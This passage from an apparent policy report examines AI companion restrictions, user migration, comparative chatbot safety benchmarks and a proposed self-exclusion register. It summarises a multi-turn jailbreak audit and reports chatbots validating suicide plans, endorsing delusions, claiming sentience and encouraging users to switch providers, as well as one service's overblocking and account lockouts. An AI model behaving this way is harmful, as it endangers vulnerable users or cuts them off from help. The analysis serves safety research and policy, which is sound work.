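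Even complete download or traffic figures for Character.AI would be hard to interpret, because a fall in visits after November 2025 could have causes other than the ban. According to Dataconomy, use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably before the ban. The company's other difficulties may also have driven people away. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company had made its product worse and was still losing a great deal of money. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" when it announced its October 2026 bankruptcy filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

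### Replika and GPT-4o

In two other cases, the companions changed but all users kept their accounts. These cases show how people react to losing a companion when they can stay with the provider.

In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning users. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that had previously joined in now replied "let's change the subject". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had made their companion a romantic partner. On the app's Reddit forum, people described companions as "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

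*Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that within weeks the company began to restore what it had removed. This makes Replika a poor test of whether users move, because someone who might have left after three months never had to decide, and anyone who had already left had a reason to return. Research on the case has focused on grief and mental health rather than on how many users left, stayed or came back.

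OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in two stages. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. After a backlash it temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw the model that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Between the two stages, a user who missed GPT-4o could pay to get it back instead of moving to a competitor.

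The loss made some users aware of how much they relied on the model. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined the first 48 hours after the August change and found that Japanese and English-speaking users reacted very differently. Some groups quickly expressed loss, while others turned to protest, irony or humour. Two days is too short to show who eventually left.

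Whether users move to another provider may depend on what they think their companion is. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who believes this, no competitor offers a substitute, and campaigning for the old model makes more sense than leaving. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that some users see the companion as separate from the platform. They can think of it as intact but restricted by the company, so moving it seems worthwhile.

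Some of the clearest accounts of users moving between providers come from *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions. When new guardrails or model updates changed how their companions behaved, participants first tried to restore the old behaviour, for example by repeating familiar phrases. Many then decided to leave ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate towards people like them. The study identifies six who moved their companions to Claude, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Many participants also said their companion had encouraged the move.

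These accounts show that a safeguard can cause people to move even when it excludes nobody. A provider that continues to serve vulnerable users, but with safer answers, may still lose some of them. All the participants were strongly attached to a companion, however, so the proportion who moved is weak evidence of how many other users would.

### Distress after a companion changes

There is more evidence on how users feel after a provider changes or restricts a service than on where they go. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform altered, restricted or closed a companion service. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them. For 19 of the occasions, the researchers analysed a total of about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software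 to classify whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect. The odds rose by 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts, though the latter estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.1%.

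Two features of a change made a larger difference. The odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more when a platform removed or severely limited something that sustained the relationship than when it did not. The odds of loneliness rose 49% more when the platform offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, than when it offered some. Only eight of the 30 changes came with such help.

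These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. The researchers included a change only if users had lost the companion entirely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. People who post in companion forums may also be more attached to their companions than most users are. The estimates are based on what people write in these forums, not on diagnoses, and the software may mistake grief over a companion's "death" for suicidal thinking.

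Even so, the findings are a warning that restrictions can themselves cause harm (c in the earlier arithmetic). Some of the distress seemed to ease within the two weeks. Do and colleagues suggest that people may have adapted, given up the companion, moved to another service or tried to rebuild the relationship. The study did not follow individuals, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

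Do and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed after about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Unlike Replika's users, Soulmate's users could not stay, and a complete closure probably pushes more people to move than the loss of one feature does.

### What people can take with them

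Moving is easier if the user does not have to start again. A memory import tool helps transfer the information an old chatbot stored about its user to a new one. In the simplest version, the user asks the old chatbot to write down everything it remembers, then pastes the text into the new one. The text might include the user's name, interests, health and family, and how the chatbot should speak. A fuller transfer uses an export of past conversations, which Character.AI, for example, lets its users download. Users also build their own migration tools. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, found discussion of these tools and of alternative platforms.

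Age settings, warning flags set after a crisis, trusted contacts and parents' alerts all stay with the old account, and pasting text into a new one does not recreate them. The new provider has to estimate the user's age itself, and a parent has to link the new account, if they know it exists. The new provider could check whether the imported text mentions that the user is 15 or was recently suicidal, but users can delete such details before pasting.

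Companions often transfer imperfectly. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* reported that their companion still said the same things on the new service, only "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that a transfer would preserve the companion's identity. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar doubts among Chinese users affected by the 2026 rules, based on 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Some users kept their original companions, some moved or rebuilt them, and others withdrew. Keeping the conversation records did not always restore shared memories or a familiar way of talking.

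In China, several large providers restricted or closed their companion services at about the same time, so users who moved to another Chinese provider could not be sure that it would not do the same. Some users turned to models on their own computers, which gave them more control but required equipment and technical skill that not everyone had. Broad restrictions may therefore push the most determined users towards models that no provider supervises, as Geist warned. Yuan and colleagues do not estimate how many people took each route.

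Export tools involve a trade-off for a provider planning a restriction. Do and colleagues recommend them because practical help seems to reduce distress, so they may lower c. But a user who can take a companion along may be more likely to move, which would raise s. For an adult leaving because a service has closed, the benefit may well outweigh that risk. If the provider is trying to interrupt a delusion that built up over months of conversation, handing over the whole conversation could help the delusion continue elsewhere. A provider could give users a readable copy without building an automatic transfer, although this would only slow down a determined user.

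Chat histories can also pass to another company without any user deciding to move. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports on a dispute over such a transfer, which arose from Character.AI's bankruptcy.

### Ordinary switching and multi-homing

People also switch chatbots for reasons unrelated to restrictions, and their habits show how easy switching is. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82.4% of active users had used at least two assistants, and 52.9% had used three or more. Many had changed their main chatbot. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another chatbot, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Of 139 ChatGPT users, only 12 had switched from another chatbot, and most of the others had started with ChatGPT.

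In the survey, Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Fourteen (about 20%) said they would switch to a competitor, and 10 (14.5%) said they would stop using AI tools altogether. This suggests that people who leave one provider do not always join another. But people often misjudge what they would do, and a price rise is very different from losing a companion.

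Some people also seem to choose a chatbot partly for how little it refuses. When asked what frustrated them most, 15% of respondents mentioned what they saw as censorship. Among users of one of the seven chatbots in the survey, its content policy was the most important reason for choosing it. A vulnerable user who wants fewer limits could choose a chatbot for the same reason.

Awan and colleagues conclude that switching takes almost no effort, since a user only has to open another browser tab. That is plausible for someone who wants help with code, but much less plausible for someone who has spent two years building a relationship with one character, as the distress and imperfect transfers described above suggest. The survey's technology-minded respondents were also mostly heavy users, and almost 80% used chatbots daily or nearly every day. The survey did not ask whether a safeguard had caused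 anyone to switch.

AI providers' market shares are changing quickly. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to around 27%. In the American app market, Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January 2026 to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%.

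ChatGPT's share can fall without people leaving it. If total visits grew by more than about 43% over the period, ChatGPT received more visits at the end than at the beginning. The shift may have come from new users choosing Gemini. Even if people did switch, the figures do not include their reasons.

### How to measure the substitution rate

Social media posts cannot supply the missing number. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which covers banned Reddit communities, points out that someone who mentions a rival platform has not necessarily moved to it. Posts do not reliably reveal age either. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used software to find posts that teenagers had probably written. In a test on 1,000 posts, the software missed 26% of those that belonged in the teenage group.

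A better study would follow the same people across services. Volunteers could let researchers record which chatbot apps and websites they used and for how long, without recording what they wrote. Recording would have to start well before the provider announced the restriction, because some people would look for alternatives as soon as they heard about it. The provider would then restrict a randomly chosen half of the volunteers first and the other half two months later. Until then, the second group would show what people do without the restriction.

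Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the results are as follows:

| | Restricted first | Restricted later |
|---|---|---|
| Used another chatbot before the announcement | 400 | 400 |
| Used another chatbot a month after the first group's restriction | 600 | 450 |

In the first group, 200 people started using another chatbot, not counting the 400 who already used more than one. About 50 of those 200 would probably have done so anyway, since the number in the second group rose by 50. The restriction therefore caused about 150 people to move, so s is 15%.

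The 400 people who already used other providers' chatbots need a separate check. If their weekly time on those chatbots rises from three hours to five, while similar people in the second group go from three hours to three and a half, the restriction has added about an hour and a half per person. They have not moved to a new provider, but they have replaced some of the use they lost.

Randomly timing a restriction would be hard to justify if the provider had strong evidence that delaying it was dangerous. For an age limit, researchers could instead compare users who were just under 18 when the limit began, and so lost access, with users who were just over 18 and kept it. This would measure only short-term moves, since a user a month short of 18 could soon return.

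The study would also need to include enough vulnerable people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, so a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about 15 of them. Researchers would need to recruit through clinics and support services, or have the provider invite people when it restricts them. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents would be hard to recruit where parents must consent, and they may be among the most likely to move.

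Phone records would miss AI use on a friend's device or a home computer, so researchers would also need to interview people. They should record false ages and new accounts with the same provider as circumvention, separately from moves to another provider. To find out whether people who moved were worse off for it, and not just how many moved, researchers should measure loneliness, sleep and suicidal thoughts for at least several months, both in people who moved and in people who did not.

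## How far protection differs between AI services

The substitution argument assumes that the service a user moves to is at least as harmful as the one they left. No study appears to have measured this relative risk, r, directly by following people who moved and comparing how they fared. Researchers have instead sent similar messages to several chatbots and counted the harmful answers. If one chatbot gives twice as many as another, moving to it has an r of roughly 2, assuming that harmful answers do equal damage on both and that people use both equally. These comparisons show large differences between services, so a move can greatly reduce or increase someone's risk.

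### Suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by researchers at a Singapore government agency and the safety group FAR.AI, tested products through the interfaces the public uses. A language model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning to act on them. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each in mid-2026. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopelessness, replacing professional care or helping with a suicide plan.

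The researchers counted the harm as sustained if a conversation contained at least five instances of these behaviours. This happened in 85% to 93% of conversations with three Character.AI characters, 82.5% with xAI's Grok 4.3 and 76.7% with Replika. The figure was 35.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing one rate by another gives a rough r for each move, and dividing 1 by r gives the share of restricted users who would have to move to cancel the benefit:

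| Move | r | Share who would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Replika to GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | More than everyone, so the benefit remains |
| GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | More than everyone, so the benefit remains |
| GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 to Grok 4.3 | 4.9 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 to Grok 4.3 | 8.3 | 12% |

If Replika turned away its suicidal users and all of them went to GPT-5.5, the restriction would still prevent nearly 80% of this kind of harm. If Anthropic did the same and only one in eight went to Grok, it would prevent almost none.

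The gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok widened as the characters went from thinking about suicide to planning it. GPT-5.5's rate of sustained harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The risk of sustained harm with Grok was therefore about 3 times that with GPT-5.5 when the characters were thinking about suicide, and 10 times when they were planning it.

These ratios depend on what counts as harm. By the stricter standard of whether a conversation contained any harmful behaviour, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally safe, as each produced some in nearly half of its conversations. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's chatbot. All four makers of the general-purpose chatbots have since released newer models.

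Another test produced a very different ranking. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies that September. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the user then declined it up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

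Asking about the user's safety was also part of a good response. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Nobody has tested which approach makes a suicidal person more likely to seek help. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped repeating the recommendation sooner, so users can't assume that a newer model is more persistent.

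### Teenagers and dependence

Protection may also depend on whether a chatbot knows how old its user is. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbot configurations in 32,555 simulated conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds. Clinicians wrote the 106 underlying scenarios and helped develop the 22 safety criteria. With no special instructions, the chatbots failed between 14.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 62.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the applicable criteria. These rates are higher than the share of conversations that went wrong, because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it.

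The researchers then repeated the test after giving the chatbot the user's age range and instructing it to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. The average failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The rate fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence and from 26% to 5% for keeping romantic or sexual boundaries.

A teenager who moves can lose this protection because age settings stay with the old account. If the new service takes them for an adult, r could be about 3.6 for emotional dependence even if both services use the same model. Among simulated teenagers, turning down help from other people raised the rate of dependence failures by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction, but by only 1.6 points with it.

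The instruction also lowered the failure rate on acute dangers for all 18 configurations. The failure rate for helping with substance misuse, for example, fell from 56% to 22%. But the instruction made little difference to some of the most serious failures. Chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases with or without it, and their failure rate in responding to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Losing an age setting would probably not make these two failures much more common.

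Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through developer interfaces (APIs) and wrote the instruction themselves. A company's own app for teenagers may have stronger or weaker protections. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the judge and one of the chatbots tested, although it matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the ratings used to check it.

### Delusions

Someone with delusions may bring months of chat history to a new service. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) approximated this situation. The researchers gave other models 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had each model write the next reply. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love.

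The share of replies with delusional content was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 50.3% for GPT-4o, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would have an r of about 0.3, and moving to Grok an r of about 1.4. The share was 86% for the original replies, mostly by GPT-4o, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because the replies were harmful, so GPT-4o's 50.3% on the rerun is a fairer starting point. Newer models have replaced all of these, but in the study, newer, larger models were not consistently safer.

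The test also supports the earlier suggestion that a fresh start can help. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short excerpt alone and 41.1% of the time with another 350 earlier messages added. A user who pastes in a long history may lose some of the benefit of moving to a safer model.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often answered users with delusions safely but without warmth, and was more dismissive than GPT-5.5. Someone who feels dismissed may look for a chatbot that agrees with them, so a provider could reduce harm on its own service while raising both s and r.

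These results also come mostly from API tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, but that chatbots behaved differently through their APIs than in their public chat interfaces. A ratio from API tests may therefore not hold for the apps people use.

### Deliberate attempts to get harmful answers

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University in Canada, tested how well chatbots resist someone trying to get harmful content. Its *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) covered six categories from a proposed Canadian law: non-consensual intimate images, cyberbullying of children, inducing children to self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism. It excluded child sexual abuse material for legal reasons.

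A language model started each conversation innocently and pushed towards a harmful goal over as many as 20 turns, in English or French. Another model judged whether the chatbot had complied in full. Of 420 attempts in May and June 2026, 145 (35%) succeeded:

| Product | Through the API | Through the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
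| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

ChatGPT's website mostly used a different model from the one tested through the API, so the website's extra safeguards may not explain its lower rate. For most products, rates differed little between English and French, but the rate for Gemini's API was 77% in English and 47% in French.

The API results matter because many smaller apps are built on the large companies' models. Steel and colleagues argue that an app that adds no safeguards inherits the model's baseline safety. A user who leaves ChatGPT for a small companion app may therefore still be talking to an OpenAI model, but without ChatGPT's other protections. The audit did not test any such apps. Developers can make a model safer than its baseline with filters and instructions, as the teenage instruction did in *SAFE-Teen*. They may also make it less safe by telling it to play a possessive lover.

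Success rates in a deliberate attack are a poor estimate of r for most vulnerable users. An attacker changes tactics to get a particular forbidden answer, but someone in distress usually isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, and the harm can build up through flattery or agreement that looks innocuous in any single reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and both these claims and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. A chatbot could behave this way even if it resisted every attack in the Canadian audit.

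The audit is more relevant to a suicidal person who asks for dangerous information and keeps rephrasing the request. In the self-harm conversations, Claude's website offered a helpline or similar resource in 11 of 12 cases, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. Across all the products, three of the 49 self-harm conversations that included such a resource still produced the harmful content.

Meta AI had a low failure rate, but it blocked 87% of conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and could lock the account for 24 hours. The audit did not count wrongly blocked requests as failures. A lockout may send a lonely or suicidal user to another service.

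Differences in protection between services can also change quickly. Google released a new Gemini model partway through the audit, and the researchers repeated the API tests. The overall success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content barely changed, but attempts to obtain self-harm content succeeded in four of 12 cases, down from ten with the old model, while cyberbullying attempts succeeded in all six cases, up from one.

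### Four companion services in Australia

General-purpose chatbots are not the only places people go. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator required Character.AI and three smaller companion services to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives their answers:

| Safeguard | Character.AI | Three smaller services |
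|---|---|---|
| Age checks | No robust check | No robust check at any of them |
| Referral to help after a self-harm prompt | Yes | None, according to the regulator |
| Checks on what users typed | On all models | Incomplete at all three, with no self-harm check at one |
| Checks on what the chatbot produced | On all relevant models | Incomplete at two, absent at one |

All four services relied on app-store ratings, a self-declared age or both. One of the smaller services told the regulator, eSafety, that a separate model offered resources when it detected self-harm, but eSafety still listed the service as not directing users to help. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, while two of the smaller services had no dedicated staff. eSafety did not test the products itself.

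Some of the answers are now out of date. By March 2026, Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and ended open-ended chat for under-18s there. One of the smaller services had blocked Australian users, another had stopped offering free chat there, and the third reported better detection of self-harm material. Australian rules on age-restricted material also took effect that month. These changes may have lowered the average r for Australians by making some of the least protective services harder to reach.

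The findings suggest that a teenager who left Character.AI for a smaller companion service in 2025 would probably have had fewer safeguards. But these extra safeguards did not make Character.AI safe. In the Singapore study, its characters did sustained harm in at least 85% of conversations the following year. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) tested five therapist characters on Character.AI. Two at first discouraged the user from stopping antidepressants, but later supported stopping and drew up plans for reducing the dose. Filters that catch prohibited words may do little to prevent a character from gradually giving in to a user.

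Few Australian children use the smaller services. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Five per cent had used Character.AI, and 1% or fewer had used each of the other three. General-purpose chatbots are therefore the more familiar alternative for most children, though perhaps not for those who already depend on a companion.

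### Open-weight models

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to check their age, alert a trusted contact or close their account. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, as its developer trained it to, but the user can alter it or download a version that someone else has altered.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones, so quality is no longer much of an obstacle to using open-weight models. But the largest ones need far more computing power than a home computer has, so the gap is wider for models that people can run themselves.

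Unmodified open-weight models are not clearly more dangerous than closed ones. Nepal and colleagues found no significant difference in how long open-weight and flagship models kept recommending help, though they compared only a few of each. When *SAFE-Teen* tested models without special instructions on acute dangers such as suicide and abuse, those from three Chinese developers that publish many of their models' weights failed 31% to 51% of the applicable criteria. Google's three Gemini models failed 52% to 56%, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed 15%.

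A small model can do well on one safety measure and badly on another. In *DelusionEval*, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on many laptops, produced delusional content in only about 13% of its replies. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies assessed for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. None of these tests covered models whose safeguards had been removed, and those models could be much worse.

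There appears to be no reliable figure for how many vulnerable users run a model at home, but the number is probably small because it takes equipment and skill. Someone in a sudden crisis is unlikely to set one up when other chatbots are immediately available, but a user who fears losing a companion after months together has more reason to learn how, as a few of the users described earlier did.

Apps are a much easier way to use open-weight models. One of the four companion services in the Australian findings relied entirely on models that volunteers had adapted and shared publicly. Such models made up about 15% of those at Character.AI and 17% at another service. These percentages count models, not conversations, but they show that people can use an openly shared model without knowing it. The app's provider can still add age checks, filters and referrals to help, even though it did not build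 the model. The number of people who use open-weight models unsupervised is therefore much smaller than the total number who use them.

### Who is likely to be worse off

Suicidal users of companion apps probably face considerably less risk if they move to one of the safest general-purpose chatbots. Restricting a companion app could therefore do a lot of good even if most of its users left, provided they moved to those chatbots. But when Character.AI barred teenagers, those who looked for replacements on Reddit often found small companion sites instead. No comparative test has covered those sites, but the Australian findings give little reason to expect them to be safer.

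For suicidal users of the safest chatbots, most alternatives are more dangerous, and a small minority of those who move can determine the overall result. Suppose GPT-5.5 turned these users away, and four in five of those who moved went to Claude Sonnet 5 while the rest went to Grok 4.3. Most would be using a safer service, but r for the whole group would be about 1.5. People who leave because they dislike safeguards may be especially likely to choose a service with fewer of them, which would raise r further.

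Teenagers probably lose protection against dependence when they move to a service that does not know their age. The evidence is less clear for people with delusions, because models differ so much and change so often. For them, r could be well below 1 if they move to a model that challenges the delusion, or above 1 if they move to one that endorses it. The estimate is least certain for people who run altered models at home, because researchers have not measured how many there are or how they fare.

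## Whether a shared self-exclusion register could work for AI

Someone who wants to give up a companion chatbot can delete the app, but nothing stops them from signing up for another. Britain, Sweden and Australia addressed the same problem in gambling by letting people register once and requiring licensed companies to refuse them. An AI register would have to work with companies that have no licence and often do not know who their users are.

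### How a register might work

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a self-exclusion register shared by competing AI providers. *Delusions by design?*, a paper on chatbots and psychosis, offers the nearest idea, which comes from psychiatry. It proposes digital advance statements, in which people with psychotic disorders set out how a chatbot should treat them if they become ill. Such a statement would mainly change how a chatbot answers, whereas a register would block access to some or all of the service.

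A register modelled on the gambling schemes could work like this:

1. A person registers on a public website, confirms an email address and phone number, and chooses what to block: companion role-play, chat between 11 pm and 6 am, or all chat.
2. They choose a period of between one week and a year, which they can extend but not shorten.
3. Participating providers check the register whenever someone logs in or opens an account. They learn which blocks apply, but not why.
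4. The provider switches off what the person has blocked, stops advertising it to them and still shows them where to find help in a crisis.
5. When the period ends, the person has to ask for access again and wait a day.

Gambling schemes differ on most of these details. Carran found exclusions lasting from 24 hours to a lifetime, some of which end automatically while others continue until the person acts to end them. A short minimum would suit AI better than gambling's usual six months, because a person attached to a companion may be willing to try a week without it. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that companion services could offer a pause that stops new conversations without deleting the user's data. This might spare people some of the distress that Reddit users expressed when they lost a companion, but keeping the companion also gives people a reason to come back.

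### Identity, licences and payment

Many chatbots ask only for an email address, which a user can replace in minutes, so a register of email addresses might stop someone acting on impulse but not someone determined to get in. *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction*, from the International Association of Gaming Regulators, lists companies with weak or no identity checks among the ways excluded gamblers keep gambling. Unlike most licensed gambling companies, chatbot companies normally have weak or no identity checks.

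Age checks would only partly help. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified adults, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* called for age verification that could work on a large scale. But software that estimates age from a face can show that someone is an adult without identifying them, and a self-exclusion register has to identify the people on it. Requiring identity documents would solve this but greatly reduce everyone's privacy. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) lists even age checks for all users among the policies to avoid.

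A gambling regulator can also require companies to join a self-exclusion register. *Changes to multi-operator self-exclusion, notification of deaths by suicide and payment services* is the British Gambling Commission's response to a consultation on requiring more kinds of betting company to join GAMSTOP. Without such a requirement, Carran warns, companies that offer self-exclusion may lose business to competitors that don't. The loss might be small for a general-purpose chatbot, but a companion app could lose its heaviest users. Bernstein proposes pre-market approval in her essay for Brookings, an American think tank. A government that adopted her proposal could make joining a register a condition of approval.

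Gambling requires money, so people can also stop themselves by having their bank block gambling payments. GambleAware, a British charity, advises doing this as well as joining GAMSTOP. A bank could block chatbot subscriptions and other purchases, but not the free versions that many chatbots offer. That might still help someone whose companion app charges for romantic features.

Some chatbots answer people who have not logged in, so there is no account to check against the register. Providers could keep these anonymous chats short and turn off memory and role-play in them. A companion chatbot usually needs to remember its user, so these limits would prevent much of the use that the register would miss, while still letting anyone ask a quick question.

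The number of services is harder to deal with. BetStop has a definite list of nearly 200 licensed companies, but anyone can build a companion site on another company's model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate of British traffic covered 110 such sites. A register could start with the few providers that most people use. This would protect people who move from one large chatbot to another, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, it could do more harm than good if enough of them switched to much more dangerous services.

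### Whether people can block only part of AI

Giving up gambling completely is a sensible goal for someone with a gambling problem, but giving up AI may not be, because people use it for school and work, and sometimes for help in a crisis. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* describes repeated accounts of people turning to general-purpose chatbots when they are alone and emotionally vulnerable, often to discuss things they feel they can't tell anyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) adds that companion chatbots often complement human relationships and support people through stress or loss. A year-long block on all chat could take away that support when the person needs it.

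Blocking only the harmful kind of use would avoid much of this drawback. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and found that signs of behavioural addiction varied with the role the chatbot played. It suggests stricter rules for high-risk roles, such as romantic partners. The posts are users' own descriptions, so they do not prove that the role caused the problem, but they give some support to blocking romantic role-play while still allowing homework help. BetStop is a rough precedent for a partial block, since most of the interviewees who took up other kinds of gambling said they gambled less overall.

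A partial block is easy to apply to a companion app, where the provider can switch off the characters. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, where the user can create the companion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes users who built romantic relationships over anywhere from 15 to more than 200 exchanges. They gave the chatbot a name, anniversary dates and a shared history, and kept these details in instructions and "memory files". To enforce a block on companion role-play, the provider would have to recognise such a relationship from the conversation. Detection software might interrupt a novelist writing a love scene and miss a user whose requests for advice gradually became a romance.

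Partial exclusion also does little for someone whose delusion concerns physics or a secret mission, since the harmful conversation may look like ordinary research. A night-time block is at least easy to define and could help people who lose sleep because they stay up using chatbots. It would need an exception for crisis support.

Partial exclusion therefore probably solves the problem for people who depend on ready-made characters or want to stop chatting at night. For people who depend on a general-purpose chatbot, its effectiveness would be limited by how well the provider's software can distinguish companionship from other uses. They might have to choose between a block that is easy to get around and one that takes away a tool they need.

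### Who would sign up

People who feel dependent are the most likely to register. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes many teenagers who wanted to cut down and asked others how, and some who had tried to stop but struggled. The paper argues that whether stopping helps or harms depends on how much control the user keeps, which favours a block that people choose for themselves. But people who post about overuse may be more aware of it than those who don't.

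Gambling data gives a rough idea of how many people might sign up. Surveys suggest that between 15% and 38% of people with gambling problems have ever used self-exclusion, with the higher figure coming from national registers. If the same shares of the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment joined a register, it would list about 180,000 to 460,000 people. That is less than 0.06% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, so providers would need very precise matching or most matches would be false, as in the earlier example of a short list. The true number could be much smaller, because many of these users may see their attachment as harmless.

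Someone in a suicidal crisis is less likely to fill in a registration form, and doing so might cut them off from a source of help. A person experiencing a delusion could see a suggestion to register as part of a plot.

People whose delusions come and go could sign up while they are well. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), an American trade magazine, describes a "digital safety plan" that patients would write with their clinicians. The plan would describe how the patient's thinking and conversations might change early in a relapse and how the chatbot should respond. According to MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here’s How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* (2025), the stored information would include the themes of past delusions, warning signs and permission for the AI to "gently intervene" if they return.

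An advance agreement of this kind can set a person's earlier wishes against their later ones. During an episode, the person may insist that they are well and demand that the provider lift the block. Giving in would defeat the agreement when the person most needs it, but refusing may overrule someone who has recovered or changed their mind. Carran notes that even in gambling, the law sometimes treats a cancellation as valid although the rules do not formally allow it. A fixed end date and a quick review by someone other than the provider would limit the harm from wrongly lifting or keeping the block.

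### Enrolment by parents, clinicians and providers

Letting people register someone else would reach those who cannot see their own problem. Families often notice it first but have no power to act. In research for the Gambling Commission, a woman referred to as Maddie asked the betting shop her father had used for over 30 years not to let him spend too much. The staff refused, saying it was his choice. She eventually arranged for his bank to limit his withdrawals to £50 a day.

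The same power could help a controlling relative cut someone off from the only place where they talk about the control. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, raises this concern about alerts to trusted adults, because a guardian could invade a young person's privacy or be the person harming them. A shared register would increase the danger, because one request could block someone from every participating chatbot at once.

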